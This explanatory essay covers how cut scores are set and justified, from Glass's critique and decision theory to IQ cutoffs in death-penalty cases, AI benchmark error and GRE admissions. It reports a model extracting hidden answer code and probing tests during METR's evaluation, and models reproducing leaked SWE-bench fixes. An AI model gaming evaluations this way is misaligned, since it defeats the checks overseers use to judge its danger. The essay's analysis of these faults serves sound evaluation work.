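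A board that knows this can choose its method to get the result it wants. Shepard reports that the committee for the US licensing exam in landscape architecture switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to produce the higher pass rates that state boards expected.

### Glass's objection

The educational researcher Gene Glass made the best-known attack on standard setting in *Standards and Criteria* (1976; journal version 1978). He argued that every method he had examined was either openly arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises.

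Glass's main reason was that most abilities are continuous. It is easy to recognise somebody who cannot type at all, but much harder to find the lowest speed at which a person can work as a secretary, because some people who type below any given speed still do the job. He compared "minimal competence" to the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology, a term that implied that one dose would kill most animals of a species and a slightly smaller one would kill none. J. W. Trevan rejected the idea in 1927 because anyone used to measuring toxicity knew that poisons did not work this way.

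Glass also objected to standards such as "80% correct", which mean little without knowing how hard the questions are. On one reading test, two questions measured the same narrow skill, recognising words spelled with "ir", but 56% of second-grade pupils could pick out "firm" and 88% could pick out "girl". The same objection applies to an AI developer that announces a percentage on a test as its danger threshold, since slightly different questions could put the same model on the other side of the threshold.

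Glass's most striking evidence came from a 1976 study by Andrew and Hecht, in which eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional exam. Nedelsky's method produced a pass mark of 46% of the questions, and a method by Robert Ebel produced one of 69%. Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass at the lower mark and only 7% at the higher one. The pass marks are the study's findings, but Glass's pass rates assume that candidates answered half the questions correctly on average. If the exam was easier than that, more people would have passed at both marks.

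Glass thought educators should judge change instead. People who can't agree whether a reading score is good will usually agree that a rise is better than a fall. He admitted that this raises the same problem again, because somebody must still decide how large a fall is tolerable.

### The replies, and what remains of each side

James Popham answered that a judgment need not be capricious. Shepard describes this as a dispute over two meanings of "arbitrary". A pass mark can be arbitrary because people had to decide it, or because they decided it thoughtlessly, and Popham held that only the second should worry anyone. Ronald Hambleton added that methods of setting a pass mark disagree in predictable ways because they define mastery differently. Popham and Hambleton both argued that flawed standards are better than none.

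Glass was right that there is no hidden correct line for a panel to discover, and measurement specialists have largely accepted this. Cizek and colleagues call it a "widely accepted tenet" that panels translate policy decisions into points on a scale rather than search for a boundary that already exists. Glass was also right about candidates close to the line, whom a test can hardly tell apart.

Hambleton's explanation of the disagreements is weaker than it looks. Shepard replies that an expert may be able to see that one method is based on a more lenient idea of competence, but a school board member cannot, and people who pass under either method are called "competent". Methods that measure different things should have different names.

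Popham and Hambleton have the better argument when somebody has to make a yes-or-no decision. Glass's alternative does not help a nursing board, which can't license a graduate just because she has improved. It would not be enough for AI models either, because a developer could find only a small increase in dangerous ability each time it compared a model with the last one, while the total increase became very large. Without a fixed line, the developer might never decide to act.

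Whether a flawed standard is better than none therefore depends on its use. Shepard says a standard needs evidence that people will make pass-or-fail decisions with or without the test, and that its benefits outweigh the harm from misclassifying people. Linn accepts pass marks for licences but thinks they do more harm than good when states use them only to report how many pupils are "proficient". Three test publishers put the proficient share of pupils in fourth-grade reading at 24%, 40% and 55%. A state could report the average score instead without losing any information it needs.

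Shepard also suggests that there is usually a range of defensible pass marks, and that the distinction between competent and incompetent is unclear only within it. The choice therefore seems arbitrary only within that range. Few people would license a nurse who got every question wrong, or fail one who missed a single question. Shepard thinks a board choosing a mark within the range should openly consider how many people each mark would fail. Jaeger advised using several methods and weighing the results together, as Kentucky did when it gave committees of teachers the results of three methods. This makes a thoughtless choice less likely, although two careful boards could still choose different marks.

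### Weighing the two errors

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to choose within that range. Suppose a board believes that a candidate is competent with probability p. Let A be the cost of admitting someone incompetent and R the cost of rejecting someone competent, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the board admits her, its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it rejects her, its expected cost is p × R. It should admit her when the first is smaller:

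(1 − p) × A < p × R

Rearranging this gives:

p > A / (A + R)

The board should admit a candidate when the probability that she is competent exceeds the harm of a wrong admission divided by the sum of the harms of a wrong admission and a wrong exclusion. If a wrong admission is nine times as harmful as a wrong exclusion, the required probability is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The board should then reject a candidate who is 85% likely to be competent, because the expected harm is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 if it admits her and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if it rejects her.

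To set a cut score, the board needs to know how the probability of competence rises with the score, which it can estimate with the contrasting-groups method. Suppose judges rate as competent 50% of the people who scored 60 and 90% of those who scored 72. The common 50% cutoff would put the line at 60, which is right only if passing an incompetent person is as bad as failing a competent one. If it is nine times as bad, the line should be 72.

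For an AI model, the worse error is usually a missed crossing. Let q be the probability that the model has crossed a capability threshold, M the cost of missing this and F the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model without extra safeguards has an expected cost of q × M, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. The developer should add safeguards when:

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are justified once the probability of danger reaches 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. With 100 models that each have a 1% chance of having crossed, restricting all of them would produce about 99 false alarms, and restricting none would produce about one missed crossing, which is equally harmful. Above 1%, restricting the models does less expected harm.

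This is the logic behind adding safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. Taken literally, the phrase would require safeguards at any probability above zero, and no test can bring the probability to zero. The formula gives a probability below which safeguards aren't needed, as long as the developer says how much worse one error is than the other.

Glass knew of this approach and was not persuaded. He argued that somebody still has to put numbers on how bad each error is, and that the numbers will vary with who does it. This objection is particularly serious for AI, because a developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed crossing. If the developer counted only a tenth of that harm, the ratio would fall from 99 to 9.9, and the developer would wait until the probability reached about 9%.

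However, people often don't need to agree on exactly how bad each kind of mistake is. Van der Linden's *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores* describes how analysts can work out all the assumptions under which the same decision is best. If a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, safeguards are the better choice whenever leaving out needed safeguards is more than nine times as bad as adding unneeded ones. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad can therefore agree to add them. They would disagree about a model with a 1% chance. The formula narrows the dispute to such cases and shows what it is about, which seems like an improvement on a bare pass mark.

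Van der Linden also thinks Glass was wrong to treat decision theory as another way of setting standards. Someone has to choose both the level of true ability that counts as competent and the test score at which to act, given that scores are unreliable. Decision theory can supply only the test score. Similarly, the 1% figure sets how certain a developer should be that a model is below a threshold, but not what the threshold should be.

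The right cut score also depends on who takes the test. Van der Linden shows that, under the most common version of the theory, a strong group of candidates should face a lower cut score than a weak one. Suppose a certain score is equally common among competent and incompetent people, so it provides no evidence either way. A candidate with that score is 95% likely to be competent if 95% of her class is, so she passes the 0.9 requirement, but she would fail with the same score in a class where only 60% are competent. This may be efficient, but many candidates will find it unfair. There is less reason to object in the case of AI models, because two models with the same score have no claim to equal treatment on that basis. A developer should be more suspicious of a middling result from a model that is much stronger overall than its predecessors.

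### What US employment law requires

American courts have had to decide when an employer's cutoff is acceptable, even though nobody can prove that a cutoff is correct. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so they would have excluded about half of all graduates. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, yet employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled that an employer must show that such a requirement is related to the job, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate.

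This concerns the test more than where the cutoff is set. Glass himself cited *Griggs* and conceded that licensing and hiring tests are usually related to performance. He objected that a test can be useful without providing a sensible cutoff.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, said that employers should normally set cutoffs at a reasonable level, consistent with what they would expect of an acceptably proficient workforce. An employer that hired from the top of a ranked list could use a higher cutoff if people below it had little chance of a job anyway, but it should consider how the higher cutoff affected different groups. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treated a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

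The most detailed dispute about how high a cutoff should be was *Lanning v. SEPTA*. The transit authority in Philadelphia required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of female applicants passed, compared with almost 60% of male applicants. The authority's expert first concluded that officers needed a higher level of aerobic fitness, but lowered the standard because it would have excluded so many women. The cutoff therefore depended partly on how many people it failed, a pattern Glass described.

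In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a cutoff with such an effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. Arguing that fitter officers are better officers was not enough, since that would justify almost any cutoff. The case went back to the trial court, which again ruled for the authority, and in 2002 a divided appeals court agreed. The majority relied on evidence that people who passed the run had a success rate of 70% to 90% on a set of job-related physical standards, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed.

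These figures are a good reason to have a running test. If one treats them as probabilities of competence, accepting the first group and rejecting the second makes sense for any required probability between 20% and 70%. Those limits apply when a wrong hire is between a quarter as bad as a wrong rejection and a little over twice as bad. If a wrong hire were nine times as bad, even the average applicant who passed the run would not have been safe enough to hire.

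The figures are much weaker evidence about the choice of 12 minutes, because they compare everyone who passed with everyone who failed. An applicant who took 11 minutes 55 seconds was probably no more capable than one who took 12 minutes 5 seconds. Still, the authority could compare how those who passed and those who failed performed on tasks like those in the job. To study an AI threshold in the same way, researchers would need to know how often models above and below it had contributed to serious harm, and there have been too few cases to calculate a rate.

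## Measurement error close to the cutoff

Chance can determine whether someone close to a cutoff passes, such as a transit-police applicant who finishes the run a few seconds over 12 minutes. The larger the test's error, the wider the range of scores around the cutoff where this can happen.

### The standard error of measurement

Psychologists define a person's true score as the average she would get over many equivalent tests. Each actual score is the true score plus an error, so the variance of scores across a population is the variance of true scores plus the variance of the errors. A test's reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores. The errors account for the rest, and taking the square root gives their typical size:

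standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a test has a reliability of 0.96, its standard error is 15 × √(1 − 0.96) = 3 points. When the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of a person's scores fall within 3 points of her true score and about 95% fall within 6. The standard error would be 1.5 points at a reliability of 0.99 and 4.7 points at 0.90.

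Suppose the cutoff is 70 and scores are whole numbers. Someone with a true score of 72 would score 70 or below about 31% of the time, while someone with a true score of 80 would do so less than once in 1,000 tests.

### A line at IQ 70

In US death-penalty cases, a few IQ points can determine whether a state may execute a prisoner. The Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, forbids executing people with intellectual disability. The clinical definitions the Court relied on, since revised, required both a low IQ and significant limitations in adaptive skills, such as communication and self-care, that began before age 18. The Court left the states to decide how to apply the rule, and some drew a line at an IQ of 70, two standard deviations below average.

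Florida required a prisoner to have an IQ score of 70 or below before a court would consider any other evidence that he was disabled. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left 71 as his lowest score.

The Supreme Court found Florida's rule unconstitutional in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), by five votes to four. The majority objected that Florida treated a score as conclusive when specialists would consider other evidence, and that it ignored the test's imprecision. With a standard error of 3 points, a score of 71 is compatible with a true score from about 65 to 77. The majority concluded that "Florida seeks to execute a man because he scored a 71 instead of 70", as reproduced in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The Court decided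 that Hall must have the chance to present the rest of his evidence, not that he was disabled.

The Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), which the opinions in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) discuss at length. The Texas court had accepted two of Moore's IQ scores, 74 and 78, and the 74 had an error range of 69 to 79. It decided that his true IQ was in the upper part of that range because he had probably been depressed during the test and had a reason to do badly. The Supreme Court ruled that such details about a person cannot narrow the test's standard range of error. Since the range extended below 70, Texas had to consider how well Moore coped with everyday life.

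### Joseph Smith's five scores

Neither decision explained what to do with several scores that all fall slightly above the line, which was the problem in *Hamm v. Smith*. An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a murder he committed in 1997. Over about 35 years he took five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove that he more likely than not has an IQ of 70 or below and adaptive deficits, and that both began before he turned 18.

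Smith's lowest score was 72, so one standard error (3 points) on either side gives a range of 69 to 75, which includes 70. But his five scores average 373 / 5 = 74.6, and averaging reduces the error. If the errors on the five tests are independent, the standard error of the average is 3 / √5, or about 1.3 points, which gives a range of 73.3 to 75.9, well above 70.

| Estimate | Value | Standard error | One standard error either side | 95% interval |
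|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 72 | 3.0 | 69.0–75.0 | 66.1–77.9 |
| Average, independent errors | 74.6 | 1.3 | 73.3–75.9 | 72.0–77.2 |
| Average, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 74.6 | 2.3 | 72.3–76.9 | 70.0–79.2 |
| Average, the same error on every test | 74.6 | 3.0 | 71.6–77.6 | 68.7–80.5 |

The lowest score is a poor estimate because it is the one most likely to contain a large downward error. The lowest of five scores is on average about 3.5 points below the true score. A man with a true IQ of 74.6 would typically have a lowest score of around 71, so Smith's 72 doesn't suggest that his true IQ is below 74.6. A rule that uses the lowest score also favours people who take more tests. Someone with a true IQ of 77 has about a 12% chance of scoring within 3 points of 70 on a single test, but about a 48% chance of doing so at least once in five tests.

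The average has a different weakness, since its narrow range depends on the errors being independent. In *Hall*, the Court warned that a test may be flawed, or that examiners may give it in a consistently flawed way, so even repeated similar scores are not conclusive. Smith's five scores have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, but they could agree this closely and still all be wrong by the same amount, for example if every test had compared him with an unrepresentative group of people. If c is the correlation between the errors on any two tests, the standard error of the average is 3 × √((1 + 4c) / 5). If c is 0.5, the lower end of the 95% interval is almost exactly 70.

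Whether a score's margin of error reaches the cutoff also depends on the confidence level. On the test that Alabama's expert gave him, Smith scored 74, with a 95% interval of 70 to 79 and a 90% interval of 71 to 78. Only the wider interval includes 70, and the Court has never specified which one to use. The confidence level is therefore a kind of cutoff too, and choosing it is as much a matter of judgment as setting the line at 70.

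### What the justices disagreed about

The federal trial court called Smith's case a close one. It noted that his lowest score might mean an IQ of 69, considered his adaptive deficits and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court at first upheld that conclusion because the range around the lowest score extended below 70. When the Supreme Court asked for clarification, the appeals court answered that it had considered all the evidence together.

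The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts may consider several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case in a one-sentence order. According to The Arc, a disability-rights organisation, the vote was five to four and the lower court's decision protecting Smith from execution stands. The order did not list the majority, but The New Republic inferred from the four dissents that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett had joined the three liberals.

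In his dissent, Justice Alito argues that it is a mistake to treat 69 as Smith's IQ just because the range around one score extends that far, since values near the middle of an interval are more likely than values at its ends. He gives the example of a defendant who took a test every year at school and scored 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Under the appeals court's original approach, the 71 would let his claim proceed despite the other 11 scores. Alito adds that tiredness, anxiety and lack of effort can all lower a score, while there is little reason for a test to overestimate someone's intelligence.

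Alito also points out that Alabama's standard requires Smith to show that his IQ *is* 70 or below, and it isn't enough that it *could be*. This is a strong argument. Even if a court ignored the other four scores, a score of 72 with an error of 3 points would imply only about a one-in-four chance of a true score of 70 or below. For the average, the chance is about 0.03% if the errors are independent and 6% if they are identical. (These figures treat all true scores as equally likely beforehand.)

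Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. She noted that Alabama had not asked the lower courts to combine the scores, and that none of the three experts, including Alabama's own, had calculated an average, a median or a composite. Alabama, Smith and the federal government accepted that the Constitution does not prescribe a single formula. She thought the Court could not properly choose between the methods without expert evidence comparing them.

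She also defended the trial court's conclusion. The American Psychological Association's handbook suggests that clinicians look at the 95% interval for each score and then use clinical judgment to interpret the whole set. The majority in *Hall* wrote, "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," and required Florida to consider Hall's other evidence even though he had seven admissible scores above 70.

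The justices seem to disagree mainly about what should be measured. If the legal question is whether Smith's IQ is 70 or below, the five scores are strong evidence that it is not, and details such as his difficulty buying groceries can't change that. If IQ is instead one piece of evidence about a wider condition, even a perfectly precise score of 74.6 would not settle whether he has that condition. Alito can cite Alabama's definition, which gives the number 70, and Sotomayor can cite the clinical definitions behind *Atkins*. The other evidence was also mixed. Smith had struggled to live independently, but he could read at an 11th-grade level, which even his own expert admitted was inconsistent with intellectual disability.

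Alito objects to an open-ended inquiry because the outcome may depend on which expert the judge believes, as the trial court admitted it largely did in Smith's case. He suggests three acceptable methods of combining scores: a composite score, the median (74 for Smith) and an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined most of his opinion, but not the section that criticises in detail how the lower courts analysed Smith's scores. Justice Thomas joined the whole opinion and wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*, which he said had produced "only confusion and absurdity".

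The composite method, which Alito describes as mathematically rigorous, might not have helped Alabama. It gives a lower result than the average when all the scores are low, because few people do this badly on five different tests, and IQ reflects how rare a performance is. Smith's scores are a total of 127 points below 100. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.8, his composite is

100 − 127 / √(5 + 20 × 0.8) ≈ 72.3

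The composite score's standard error is about 1.5 points if the errors are independent, so the 95% interval is 69.4 to 75.2. Alito would let a court reject a claim on the composite alone only if the interval excluded 70, and this one includes it. But with a correlation of 0.9, the composite would be 73.5, with an interval of 70.8 to 76.3. Nobody had calculated this for Smith, which supports Sotomayor's view that the Court had too little evidence to choose a method.

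Sotomayor cites the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argued that when a person's scores are all near the boundary, his true score may be even lower. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, which would normally move an estimate up towards 100. But the calculation suggests the association could be right for a different reason, since a composite of several low scores is lower than their average.

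Alabama's standard of proof, more likely than not, treats the two errors as equally bad. Many people would think it much worse to execute someone with an intellectual disability than to spare someone without one. If it were nine times as bad, a rule that weighed the errors accordingly would spare Smith whenever the probability that he was disabled exceeded 10%. If an IQ of 70 or below settled the question, his lowest score alone would put him above 10%, but his average would not, even if both had the same measurement error. A court therefore has to decide which scores to use before it can weigh the consequences of being wrong.

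### Sampling error in an AI benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage it completes correctly. If a model answers a proportion p of n unrelated questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) / n). A model that scores 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. Halving the error to 2 points would take 400 questions.

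A benchmark score has measurement error even if the model gives the same answers every time. The developer wants to know how the model would do on all the questions of this kind that it could have asked, and the 100 in the benchmark are only a sample. Running the same questions again doesn't make the sample larger. Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones, because a model that misunderstands a program may get all ten questions about it wrong.

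Suppose a developer decides that a model has reached a capability threshold if it could correctly answer 85% of all questions of a certain type. A model that scores 80% on 100 of them appears to fall short, but a model whose true rate was exactly 85% would score 80% or lower about one time in ten. To keep the chance of missing such a model below 5%, the developer would have to add safeguards at any score of 79% or more. With 400 questions, it could raise that minimum to about 82%. A larger test therefore lets a developer avoid some false alarms without missing more models that have reached the threshold.

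### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only sampling error. If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong on a tenth of its questions, a model that can solve 80% of the questions will score about 72%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval would be roughly 71% to 73%, which is narrow but excludes the true value of 80%.

SWE-bench Verified, which developers have widely used to track progress in coding, had faults of this kind. For each of its 500 problems, taken from real open-source software projects, the model receives a description and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded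 that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The engineers had already tried to remove such problems when OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, with three experts reviewing each one.

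The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the slow progress may have had more to do with the benchmark than with the models. The standard error at 80.9% is 1.8 points, far less than the possible effect of the faulty problems.

Other errors raised the scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points in total. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included information recalled from release notes about a parameter that the hidden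 tests required.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automated checks followed by a researcher's review identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). An independent audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

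If all 200 broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, no model could have scored above 72.6%, but the best reached 80.3%, so some of those tasks must have let models pass. Some had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which was the fault engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Copying also raised some scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

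These faults would be difficult to correct by adding or subtracting a few points. Strict tests lower scores, while lax tests and leaked answers raise them, and the net effect depends on how much each model has memorised. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lax. These faults matter for release decisions because OpenAI says it considers such results when it applies its Preparedness Framework.

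### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring rules can matter even more than faulty questions. METR, which compared the companies' safety frameworks, also estimates how long a task AI models can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

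When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the tests were checking. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
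|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Under the usual rule, the upper end of the interval is already eight times the lower end. Counting the disputed attempts as successes instead of failures multiplies the estimate by about 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks for a person. Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

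Either rule can mislead a judgment of danger. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's capability, since a model that stole the answer to a task might also have been able to do it honestly, and evaluators could then miss that the model has crossed the threshold. If cheating counts as success, a weak model may look capable, because finding an answer in a badly protected file does not show that the model could do weeks of work where no such file exists. The ability to find the file may be dangerous in itself, but it is not the ability the test is meant to measure. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model might have a different time horizon with different prompts.

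METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The Supreme Court similarly required Florida to look at other evidence when a score is inconclusive. But some of METR's other evidence came from OpenAI, whose model it was judging. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

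## Combining several abilities into one verdict

Anyone who looks beyond a single inconclusive score must decide how to combine the evidence. Two reasonable ways of combining the same scores can give opposite verdicts, even if every score is exact.

### Averages and minimums

Suppose a candidate scores 90, 90 and 30 on the three parts of an exam, and the cutoff is 60. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one part makes up for weakness in another, usually through an average. Her average is (90 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 70, so she passes. Under a conjunctive rule, she must score at least 60 on every part, so she fails because of the 30.

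The better rule depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) compares two stages of a psychology degree. First-year courses are broad introductions, so a student who does badly in one may still become a good psychologist. Each course in a specialised master's programme covers something the student will need, and a high grade in one doesn't replace the knowledge missing from another.

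Many institutions mix the two rules. They might require an average of 60 and at least 40 in every part, in which case the candidate above fails. In 2011, Erasmus University Rotterdam began requiring psychology students to earn all 60 first-year credits or leave, but let them offset low grades with high ones. It also limited how many exams they could retake. Yocarini notes that these choices matter mostly for students near the cutoff, since strong students pass under any of the rules.

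Measurement error also affects the two rules differently. Suppose a student's true score is 65 in each of three parts, and each part has an independent standard error of 5 points. She has an 84% chance of reaching 60 in any one part, but a 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 60% chance of reaching it in all three. Her average has a standard error of 5 / √3 ≈ 2.9 points, so she has a 96% chance of averaging at least 60. A student with a true score of 55 in every part would pass about 4% of the time on the average and 0.4% of the time if every part counted separately. A conjunctive rule therefore wrongly excludes more people and wrongly admits fewer. Letting the stronger student retake each part once would raise her chance of passing all three to about 93%.

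AI developers' safety frameworks mostly require safeguards when a model reaches the threshold for any one kind of danger. A model that reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity needs the safeguards for that level even if it is weak in biology, which makes sense because that weakness does not make a cyberattack less harmful. An average across domains could hide a dangerous strength, which is a problem for any single index of AI ability.

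### Tasks made of steps

Within one domain, the dangerous task may be a chain of steps that must all succeed, as in making a weapon or breaking into a protected network. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task requires a model to complete ten steps, and it has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A model that looks reliable on every step would therefore fail the whole task about two times in three.

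The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that the model gets one attempt at each, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If the model fails every step on the same 10% of runs, perhaps because it misunderstood the target from the start, it completes the task 90% of the time. If no run has more than one failure, every run has exactly one, and the model never completes the task. The 35% is one of many results consistent with 90% at each step. If the model notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 90% chance, it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and at the whole chain about 90% of the time.

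Small improvements at each step also compound. Raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing ten steps from 35% to 60%, so a developer that tests only single steps could see a modest rise in scores and miss a much larger rise in the ability it worries about.

Testing a model on only one step of a task can overstate or understate the danger. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 30% chance of completing the tenth, which gives it about a 12% chance of completing the whole task. A test of any strong step would make the model look far more dangerous than it is when working alone. A test of the weak step would make it look harmless, but if the user could do that step himself, the chance of success would rise to 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%. The meaning of a test result therefore depends on who would use the model and what they can already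 do.

Averages can even rank two models in the wrong order. If the scores of 90, 90 and 30 are a model's percentage chances of success at three necessary steps, it completes the task 24% of the time. A model that scores 65 at every step has a lower average than the first model's 70, but completes the task 27% of the time.

### The dispute over GRE cutoffs

Graduate admissions in the United States provide some evidence about the effects of single-score cutoffs. Many programmes have asked applicants for scores from the GRE, an Educational Testing Service (ETS) test of verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and analytical writing. Some have rejected applicants below a minimum score without considering the rest of their applications.

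ETS itself advises against this. One of its leaflets says that a programme should never deny admission on GRE scores alone, and ETS's *Best Practices for Admissions with GRE Scores* tells programmes, "Don't use cut scores," because they might lose a good applicant. ETS's *Using GRE® scores successfully* also recommends considering the three scores separately, since a single score hides an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. ETS has a commercial interest in keeping the test in use and in avoiding blame for how programmes use it. But its point about separate scores is right, because a candidate with an average of 70 may still have a 30 among their scores.

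Programmes have often ignored the advice. An ETS study found that only 10% of schools followed the guidelines and almost 30% used a cutoff, according to an undated page by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. Other departments used a cutoff without announcing it. An American Physical Society module on GRE scores quotes a faculty member who told the researcher Julie Posselt there was "No hard cutoff, but used as a first cut", and added that GRE scores counted for more than undergraduate grades.

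A first cut of this kind makes the rule conjunctive for anyone below it, because nobody reads the strong references that might have compensated for a low score. Only the remaining applicants have their whole application reviewed. Departments usually make such a cut for practical reasons. If it takes half an hour to read an application properly, 500 applications take 250 hours, and ETS's advice doesn't cover how a department should find that time.

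The most influential criticism concerned who falls below the cutoff. AAVMC (2021), the association of American veterinary colleges, quotes a 2014 *Nature* article by Casey Miller and Keivan Stassun, who cited ETS data showing that women scored 80 points lower on average than men in the physical sciences, and African Americans scored 200 points lower than white people. These figures must refer to the old 200-to-800 scale, because the current one covers only 40 points.

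A cutoff can turn such a gap in average scores into a much larger difference in pass rates. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points, and a department sets its minimum at the white average. Half of white applicants would pass, but only about 9% of Black applicants would. In hiring, US agencies would treat even a much smaller disparity in pass rates as evidence of adverse impact.

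Unequal schooling would produce a gap even on an unbiased test, so the gap does not prove bias. FairTest reports that most of the differences between racial groups disappeared or shrank dramatically when researchers compared people with similar family incomes, which suggests that the scores partly reflect earlier opportunities. Even if the scores measure current ability accurately, a department that wants to know how far an applicant could develop has a reason to consider other evidence too.

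Critics also point to biomedical PhD programmes in which quantitative scores had almost no correlation with how many first-author papers students published. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it leaves out everyone the programmes rejected. *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education* (Morgan, 2010) explains that studying only part of the range of scores makes a test look less predictive than it is. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants and scores vary half as much among those admitted, the correlation in that group falls to about 0.28. A compensatory admissions rule can reduce it further, because a programme that admits people with low scores only if they have unusual research experience should expect many of them to do well.

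An article in Inside Higher Ed concludes that programmes should give GRE scores less weight but not discard them, because a review of the whole applicant should include all useful information. That is probably right where the scores add something to the rest of the application, but it doesn't justify setting a minimum score.

### Trials of college placement

The GRE studies can't show how rejected applicants would have done if admitted. Researchers can answer a similar question at community colleges, because these colleges admit nearly everyone and use tests to decide which courses new students may take. A student below the cutoff must first take a remedial course, which requires time and money but earns no credit towards a degree.

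*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) followed 12,796 students who took placement tests between 2016 and 2017 at seven colleges of the State University of New York. The researchers randomly assigned about half to their college's usual method, which relied on test cutoffs, and the rest to a formula that combined the test score with high-school grades and other information, such as years since leaving school. They built the formulas from the records of earlier students, and college staff set the minimum predicted chance of passing. Students did not know which method had decided their placement.

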